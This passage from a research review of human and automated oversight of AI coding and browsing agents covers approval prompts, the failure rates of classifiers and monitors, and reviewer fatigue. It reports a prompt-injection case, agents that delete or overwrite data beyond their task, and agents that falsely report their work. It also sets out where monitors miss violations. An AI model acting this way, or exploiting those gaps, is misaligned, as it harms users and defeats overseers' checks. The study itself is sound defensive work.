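Yan didn't collect reasons, so it is unclear why they approved so much. The strictest people may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the requests, but this can't explain the lower total, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how well they were protected.

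One of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was not alarming, and 88% of people approved it even when they decided everything themselves. Excluding that call, the approval rates are still 61% with rules and 32% without them. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was 25 points in the original sample. A larger limitation is that nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

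Of 35 people, 23 chose "ask" as their rule for private information. "Never" would have blocked both overreach actions without blocking anything the tasks required, but people couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule. An interface could show examples of the requests that "ask" would produce and offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named person.

Yan also suggests that software could propose such rules when someone keeps approving the same thing. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, not a preference. It would be safer to propose the rule at a quiet moment, list the approvals that prompted it and leave it inactive until the person accepts it.

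Developers seem to require approval for too few actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python script to run, and a script can do almost anything.

Rules also depend on software categorizing each tool correctly. When Yan tested a language model on this task, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. A standing rule is therefore best for a narrow action that should always get the same answer, and the agent's credentials should also be limited in case the software misclassifies a tool.

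### Choosing when to check

A person can check an agent's work at chosen points instead of judging single actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found that the participants usually followed the same sequence. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back to *diagnose* which step had failed, told the agent how to *correct* it, and waited while the agent *redid* the work from there.

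Checking often takes time, but checking rarely means more steps to search and repeat. Zhou and colleagues calculate the checkpoints that minimise the expected total. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step takes equally long to check and repeat, the expected remaining time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*d*(*m* − *i*) + *f* + *r*(*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

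where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time to confirm, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *f* the time to explain the correction and *r* the time to redo one step. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, using the best remaining checkpoints, and it is zero after the last step.

If the agent gets step *k* right with probability *pₖ*, the chance that all the steps are right is

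*P* = *pᵢ*₊₁ × … × *pⱼ*

and the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one is

*Q*(*m*) = *pᵢ*₊₁ × … × *pₘ*₋₁ × (1 − *pₘ*)

The equation includes *V*(*m* − 1) because the agent may get the repeated steps wrong again. A program solves the equation backwards from the last step and can leave out *f*, because the user has to explain each error no matter when she finds it. The model also leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

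### A two-step example

Suppose the night operator's agent has to copy old logs to another disk and then delete the originals. It gets each step right 90% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10 seconds.

Once she has verified the copying, only the deletion remains:

*V*(1) = 10 + 0.1 × [3 + 10 + *V*(1)], so *V*(1) ≈ 12.6 seconds

If she checks after both steps, the expected time is

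*T* = 10 + 0.9 × 12.6 + 0.1 × [3 + 10 + *T*], so *T* ≈ 25.1 seconds

If she checks only at the end, it is

*T* = 10 + 0.1 × [3 + 20 + *T*] + 0.09 × [6 + 10 + 12.6], so *T* ≈ 16.5 seconds

Checking once saves almost nine seconds. If each step took two minutes to redo, checking twice would be slightly quicker, at about 50 seconds compared with 53.

But the single check comes after the deletion. If the copy failed, the originals are gone and the agent can't copy them again. The equation doesn't account for this loss because it minimises only time. The operator needs a check between copying and deleting, even if it takes her nine seconds, or the software could compare the copies with the originals and block the deletion if they differ. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model measures only time and suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

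As agents become more accurate, placing checks to save time does less to prevent harm. For a 16-step task, the model places a check after nearly every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one at the end when it gets 99% right. A step where a rare error could empty a bank account would still warrant a check beforehand.

### How the checkpoints performed

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

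The time saved by the checkpoints depended on when the agent made its error. They saved about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower for late errors. Every run in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and the checkpoints would only add time to those, so the average saving in use would be smaller.

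Since early errors do the most damage, the agent's plan is a natural place for a check. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger, but they clearly engage more with plans. Approving a plan doesn't cover actions the agent adds later. For example, an operator who approves the plan "free some disk space" has not agreed to the deletion of any particular file.

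### Claude Code's automated review

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It has since announced the same default for most Claude apps. Many developers would otherwise have had no review, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the feature as it launched. Without review, the agent can read and search files and edit those inside the project folder, where developers can inspect and reverse the changes. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.

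The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one can't affect the decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter blocked.

At launch, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite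 the project's history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a destination for code is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Auto mode now refuses certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and the user can't override the refusal without switching modes or running the command herself.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. At the launch error rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks by chance. Reaching the limit suggests that the agent keeps attempting something risky or that the classifier is wrongly blocking harmless actions in this project. The person who takes over may not have looked at the session for hours and will need time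 to catch up.

### Fewer harmful sessions?

Anthropic compared the two arrangements in real use in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that allowed it to use their data. A language model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

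Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose that out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, the safety systems flag 100 manual ones and 300 automated ones. At those percentages, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would be harmful, and the advantage would disappear. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

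Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users were already doing so, the manual sessions included more opportunities for serious damage. Session length could have the opposite effect, since auto mode lets an agent work for longer, which gives it more opportunities to cause harm.

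Using a model as the grader could also make auto mode look safer than it is. The classifier's typical error is to find consent where the user gave none, and the grader had to make almost the same judgment. If it made the same error, it would count some of the classifier's misses as actions the user had requested. A sample graded by people who didn't know which mode each session had used would reveal this, but the article reports none.

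Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more code changes. The company did publish an unfavorable figure, its own 17% miss rate, but an outside group should still repeat the comparison on a sample of all sessions.

The evidence makes it plausible that automated review is safer than developers' usual habit of clicking through requests, but it doesn't show that it is safer than careful reading. Anthropic's engineering article says auto mode is no replacement for careful reading on high-stakes systems.

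### When a request is worth its cost

A simple rule can help to decide which actions should go to a person. Ask when

*p* × *C* × *r* > *a*

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *C* the cost of the harm, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches it and *a* the cost of asking. The left side is the average harm that a request prevents.

Suppose each approval request costs $1 in the reviewer's time and lost concentration. The table uses catch rates of 60%, the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when they made every decision, and 14%, roughly the share of dangerous commands that 1,053 paid testers caught in an Anthropic experiment. The two studies involved very different tasks, and the other figures are invented.

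| Action | *p* | *C* | Harm prevented at 60% | Harm prevented at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deleting old logs** | 0.05% | $5,000 | $1.50: ask | $0.35: don't ask |
| **The same, after a classifier has allowed it** | 0.0085% | $5,000 | $0.26: don't ask | $0.06: don't ask |
| **Deleting a customer database, after a classifier has allowed it** | 0.0085% | $500,000 | $25.50: ask | $5.95: ask |

The lower probability assumes that the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and that the reviewer is as good at catching those as any others. If the same ambiguous instruction misleads both the classifier and the reviewer, she will catch fewer of them.

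An action can be unsafe even when it isn't worth asking about. With a 14% catch rate, a request about the logs isn't worth $1, but each deletion still loses an average of $2.50 without a classifier. The designer should reduce that loss in some other way, such as by moving the logs to a holding area. Even when asking is worthwhile, it may not be enough. For the database, a reviewer who catches 14% still leaves about $37 of the $42.50 average loss.

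The cost of wrongly refusing safe requests belongs on the right side of the rule, with the other costs of asking. If the reviewer refuses 5% of safe requests and each refusal costs $20 in delayed work, asking costs about $2 instead of $1. The request about the logs is then no longer worthwhile, even at a 60% catch rate.

As the operator gets busier, *a* rises and *r* probably falls, so a designer who tests each request separately will tend to send the operator too many.

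The probabilities are hard to estimate, especially for rare harm, but rough values are often enough to separate the cases. The night operator's agent can measure disk usage without asking, and a standing rule can forbid it from touching the backups. A classifier can review each move of old logs to the holding area. Permanent deletion should wait for the operator's approval in a quiet hour and for a check that the copies are complete.

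## Showing the reviewer enough to judge an agent's action

Sending the right requests to the operator doesn't help if she can't judge them. Suppose the night operator's agent asks to run `python3 cleanup.py`. She can read the whole command and still have to guess whether to press Yes or No, because the files it will delete depend on the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

### Requests that nobody could judge

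Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and found approval requests that didn't show what a command would do. In one, the prompt showed a routine-looking command, `python3 setup.py`, and approving it let the script run whatever code it contained. A build command can be just as opaque, because it may run scripts that come with the project's libraries as well as compiling the project. A malicious script could read the developer's private login key while the prompt shows nothing unusual.

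Longer commands show the reviewer more but are hard to read. To replace one word in one file, a coding agent asked permission to run a command line that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One of the reviewer's options was to tell the agent to stop asking about that editing command.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. At least six reports had both problems. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file a report when a prompt has worked. The two problems are also hard to separate, since someone who gets hundreds of prompts a session, many of them meaningless, has a reason to switch them off.

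The agents' own accounts were often no help afterwards. In the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false claims in 11%. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. Of the reports that include whether the user could recover, 40% describe permanent harm.

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can reread code until they understand it, but to approve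 an action they must predict what a command will do, and its effects may never appear in the code.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though cautious people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky requests closely. They leave it to future studies to test whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions.

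### A permitted action with a forbidden result

Showing the script would help with the cleanup command, but some requests are misleading even when the prompt fully describes the action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor.

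An agent's request to send a file to the auditor may break the user's rule solely because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, even though the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure. In a local failure, the problem is visible in the request itself, such as a recipient the user has ruled out.

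Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original instruction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember that it said "summary totals only".
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, the file and the recipient come from a record of what the agent is about to do, not from its own description. If any of them changes after the review, the software checks again.
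3. **State the combined consequence.** A sentence above the buttons says that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and the next says that the auditor would receive it.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen marks any gaps in the record.

The statement doesn't call the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer with the instruction. A verdict would also have made the experiment unfair by giving people with this screen an extra fact.

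### Eighty reviewers and four screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of four screens to 20 of them. Each person made 12 decisions about requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were dangerous.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, the Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

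| | Short description | Exact action | Instruction and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous requests approved** | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| **Safe requests approved** | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| **Comprehension** | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| **Median decision time** | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| **Workload score (higher is harder)** | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

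Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more information. The third screen introduced the instruction and the log together, so it's unclear from the study which of the two helped. The instruction is worth testing alone because it takes one line to display, while a log can take pages.

The benefit of organising the facts is much less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for dangerous requests was 7.9 points lower among people with the Ledger than among people with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The result favours the Ledger but is compatible with no benefit. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and they don't say whether they assigned people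 to the screens at random.

Safe approvals also fell slightly, from 110 of 120 with the short description to 105 with the log and 103 with the Ledger. The difference between the log and the Ledger is small, but its interval includes a loss of almost 11 percentage points. Across all four screens, people refused many more dangerous requests and only a few more safe ones, so they did not simply become stricter.

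People decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, and the interval for this difference just excludes zero. Their workload was practically the same with both, and far higher than with the short description. Organising the evidence seems to save people some of the effort of piecing it together, but they still have to read it.

Those seconds reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. The three agents in the earlier approval queue took up 55% of the reviewer's time at 33.2 seconds per request, but would take up about 27% at 16.3 seconds. The real shares are probably higher, because these times are medians and the calculation needs means, which a few long reviews can pull well above the median.

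The Ledger helped with some kinds of request, but not with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one short statement is too compressed when data passes through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. With only 30 decisions per screen, the study could also have missed a real difference.

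### When software has to work out the consequence

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, but in real use, software has to determine the consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects, and tracks the sources of each file. A new file's sources include everything the agent used to write it, along with the sources of that material. If the agent reads both the raw rows and the totals before it writes report.csv, the monitor links the file to both, even if the agent copied only the totals. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps sensitive data from losing its label when the agent copies it into a new file.

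The monitor classifies each action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its record has gaps. In a test with 120 scripted violations, it caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Cumulative violations were harder to catch. It caught 69 of 80 with the family tree and 48 without it.

These misses could cancel almost half of the Ledger's advantage over the log. In the experiment, people approved 27.5% of cumulative violations with the Ledger and 36% with the log. Suppose the monitor catches 86% of these violations, and the reviewer approves 27.5% of the ones it catches and 55% of the ones it misses, as people did with only a short description. She would then approve about 31% overall, and she might approve more if a confident but incomplete statement reassured her.

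The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked everything it classed as a violation or unknown, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. Results for a second agent were similar. The reviewer can probably help more by focusing on the unknown cases, where the software can't decide.

### Displays that made people more confident

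Nobody has yet tested how reviewers respond to wrong statements on the Ledger, but a related project gives reason to worry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants mostly judged finished answers rather than proposed actions, so the studies are only indirect evidence about how people approve actions.

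In the first study, the display listed every step the agent took, with summaries in between. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser had gained only two.

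The second study tested three shorter summaries. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures are rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong.

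In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the evidence. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The confidence result is uncertain, and the gain in speed is even less certain.

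The display showed a tick for any requirement the agent recorded as met, even when that claim was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

In the approval study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the Ledger than with the log. The Ledger's independent record is a plausible reason. But Ledger users never saw a false statement, so the study didn't test whether they would have trusted one. Until someone tests this, an approval screen should show a tick only for facts that software other than the agent has checked.

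### Watching two panels at once

Even accurate information does little good if the reviewer is looking elsewhere. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with a pre-ticked consent box. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing eight others. One panel showed the agent's plan as text, and another showed its actions.

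Eight people said they switched between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, such as whether it had picked the cheapest product. Some looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had selected and overlooked manipulation elsewhere on the site.

Supervision still helped overall. People did better as supervisors in ten of the 16 tasks and worse in two. Tang and colleagues count 14 tasks as improved, but that includes four in which everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent. Supervisors often succeeded without recognising the manipulation, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

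Nobody in the study used a single panel, so the evidence against the split screen comes from what people reported and how they behaved. Still, putting an explanation beside the thing it explains takes little effort. An approval request should show the instruction, the action and its effect together, and let the reviewer open the history from there.

### Running the command before approving its effects

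A reviewer can judge changes to files without having to predict what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which acts as a staging area for every file the agent can change. The night operator could let `cleanup.py` run and then check the list of files it had deleted while the originals were still on the disk. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can block access to a sensitive file and ask the user first. The request names the file, no matter which command is trying to read it.

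Agents using YoloFS detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as usual, with fewer interruptions. This is good evidence that YoloFS keeps damage reversible, but it can't hold back a payment, and a tired operator may still overlook one bad deletion in a list of hundreds.

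### A checklist for one request

Suppose the night operator has told the agent to delete old logs but keep everything in the incident folder. An hour ago, the agent moved 12 files from that folder into the old logs. Its request to delete the old logs looks harmless, like the request to send report.csv. The table shows what her screen should contain and how far the approval study tested each item.

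| Item | What the operator sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Original instruction** | "Delete old logs, but keep everything in the incident folder." | Tested only together with the log: unsafe approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5% |
| **Exact action** | Delete all 340 files in the old-logs folder | Tested: unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% |
| **Cumulative effect** | This deletes 12 files that came from the incident folder | Tested as part of the Ledger: unsafe approvals fell from 32.5% to 24.2%, but the gain is uncertain |
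| **Reversibility** | Permanent: the last backup does not contain the 12 files | Not tested |
| **Independent evidence** | The server's record of the move, separate from the agent's description, "Remove old logs" | Not tested separately |

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, 19% of the responses mentioned ways to limit or undo mistakes, and 35% were requests to see what the agent does and why. Neither figure shows that a line about reversibility improves reviewers' decisions. Such a line could even make reviewers careless if it says an action can be undone when it can't.

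The main argument for independent evidence is that agents' own accounts can be wrong. In the same survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A direct test could give two groups the same screen, filled with the agent's statements for one group and statements from a separate record for the other, with some false statements in both.

A fuller request also takes longer to read. In the earlier example of three decisions in one minute, a delete request that took 33 seconds instead of 20 would make the operator 13 seconds late. Removing the evidence would save that time but leave her guessing again. The extra reading time is another reason for the agent to ask early.

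The record will sometimes have gaps, and a screen that doesn't show them makes the request look safer than it is. When Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor incomplete records, blocking every unknown case cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. They suggest sending such cases to the reviewer and naming the missing evidence. If the operator reads "origin of 12 files unknown" and the disk still has room, she can refuse the request and look into it in the morning.

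## Keeping approval from becoming automatic

A complete request helps only if the operator still reads it. By the fiftieth request of her shift, the night operator may press Yes on a deletion that includes 12 incident files, even though the screen lists them. There are at least three reasons reviewers start approving requests without reading them, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Cause | What weakens the response | What should restore it |
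|---|---|---|
| **Habituation** | The same signal keeps coming, without consequence | A rest from the signal, or a change in it |
| **Rarity** | Almost every case turns out to be safe | More dangerous cases among those she reviews |
| **Time on task** | She has been watching for too long | A break |

### Warnings, hidden tools and a jumping pointer

The best evidence on habituation comes from a field experiment with phone apps. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), had students install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. At first they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one of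 these. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%.

The rarity of forbidden permissions can't explain this fall, because more than a third of the warnings (2,695 of 7,248) listed one. Long sessions can't explain it either, since the 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Some students may have deliberately decided that the warnings didn't matter, because nothing bad happened when they ignored one. Rejecting an app also meant finding another to install.

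Brain scans suggest that habituation to warnings is partly involuntary. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. When Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days, the response partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

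People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in displays of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Very rare dangers may be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been the hardest to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, approval reviewers also look for many kinds of danger, and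 even if 1% of requests are dangerous, each kind is rarer than that.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one (a higher criterion, *c*, in signal detection theory), but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other things (sensitivity, *d′*). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the criterion, so the average shift is probably too high, but the direction is consistent. A reviewer who has seen 500 harmless commands may therefore notice the same warning signs as before but need more of them before she refuses a command.

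Evidence on how time on task affects detection goes back to the Second World War, when Britain's Royal Air Force worried that its radar operators were missing targets. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and reporting the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, but a half-hour break restored it.

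The double step lasted only a moment, but an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes watching for brief signals from examining X-ray images, which stay in view until the expert moves on. Mackworth's result therefore applies most directly to an operator who watches an agent's output scroll past. For someone answering requests, rarity and habituation are probably larger problems.

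### Alerts in the clinic

Doctors have had a similar problem for years. Their software warns them about drug interactions and overdue tests, and they override many of the warnings. In a 2017 study of alert fatigue, Jessica Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians.

Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, although simple habituation predicts that it should.

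An override may be correct, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years. The records also can't prove that extra reminders caused the overrides, because patients who set off many reminders are often sicker, so their doctors may have something more urgent to do. The study is still a useful check on the laboratory results. It suggests that a designer should first remove requests that tell the reviewer nothing new, such as an agent's second request for a deletion she refused ten minutes ago.

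### One dangerous command among many

The most direct test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

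Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat.

All three causes predict that decline, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Anthropic's article also doesn't say whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

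The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The code wasn't theirs, and someone who assumes a test environment is disposable may reasonably let an agent delete things in it. Higher stakes would probably help, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though rarity affected searches more than reward did. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

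Anthropic published the result to support making its own software the default. It doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the kind its classifier was built to stop. The article also omits how often the testers refused safe commands, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission requests overall, *d′* would be about 0.8 and *c* about 1.5, meaning that they were poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse.

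Even with these reservations, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The result is also a reason for caution about the approval screens that Hossain and colleagues compared. Half of the requests in their study were dangerous, and people who saw only a short description approved 55% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, approved 86%. The people and tasks differed, but rarity would tend to raise the approval rate, so a better screen may stop a smaller share of dangerous requests in daily use than in the study.

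### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and infers that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of an agent's requests if 99% of them were safe.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first refuses all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones that looked odd. The second refuses 30 at random and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so a company can tell them apart only if it knows which requests were dangerous, either from a later investigation or because it planted some itself.

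Review times can also help show whether a reviewer read what she was asked to approve. If she spends two seconds on a long shell command, she can't have read it. But spending 30 seconds doesn't show that she did, because she may have been on the phone for most of that time.

Users reject far more plans (39%), but that doesn't prove that they would catch a dangerous one, or that they would read permission requests more closely if these looked like plans. Perhaps about 40% of plans do need changes, and readers who expect problems object more readily. This would fit the research on rarity, and redesigning the dialog would not change it.

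### What a person adds after the software

A cautious company might have a person approve every command the automated reviewer has allowed. Anthropic's experiment offers a way to estimate how much this would help, because the testers and the software judged the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Software allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
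| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The software allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of them, or about 5%. If the testers and the software had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16, or 13.6%. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, though with only six refusals the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Adding the testers raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

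This is probably because people refuse commands with obvious signs of danger, which the software also detects. The software had already blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused.

The software also makes dangerous requests rarer among those that reach the reviewer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. If the software stops 89% of those and 0.4% of the harmless ones, it passes on about 9,870 requests, of which 11 are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous requests would have to answer about 18,000 requests for each one she stops, which would take 25 hours at five seconds per request.

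The overlap also weakens the case for some of the requests considered earlier. Asking for approval to delete a customer database, after a classifier had allowed the deletion, prevented an average of $5.95 of harm if the reviewer caught 14% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer catches 5%, asking prevents about $2 of harm, which still exceeds a $1 cost of asking, but by much less.

These figures probably underestimate a reviewer who knows things the software does not. The night operator may know that tomorrow's investigation needs the old logs, whereas the testers, working on a stranger's project, had no such knowledge. The company should therefore send her the requests that depend on such knowledge and those the classifier flags as doubtful, instead of having her recheck everything the classifier checks.

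### Which remedies are worth their cost

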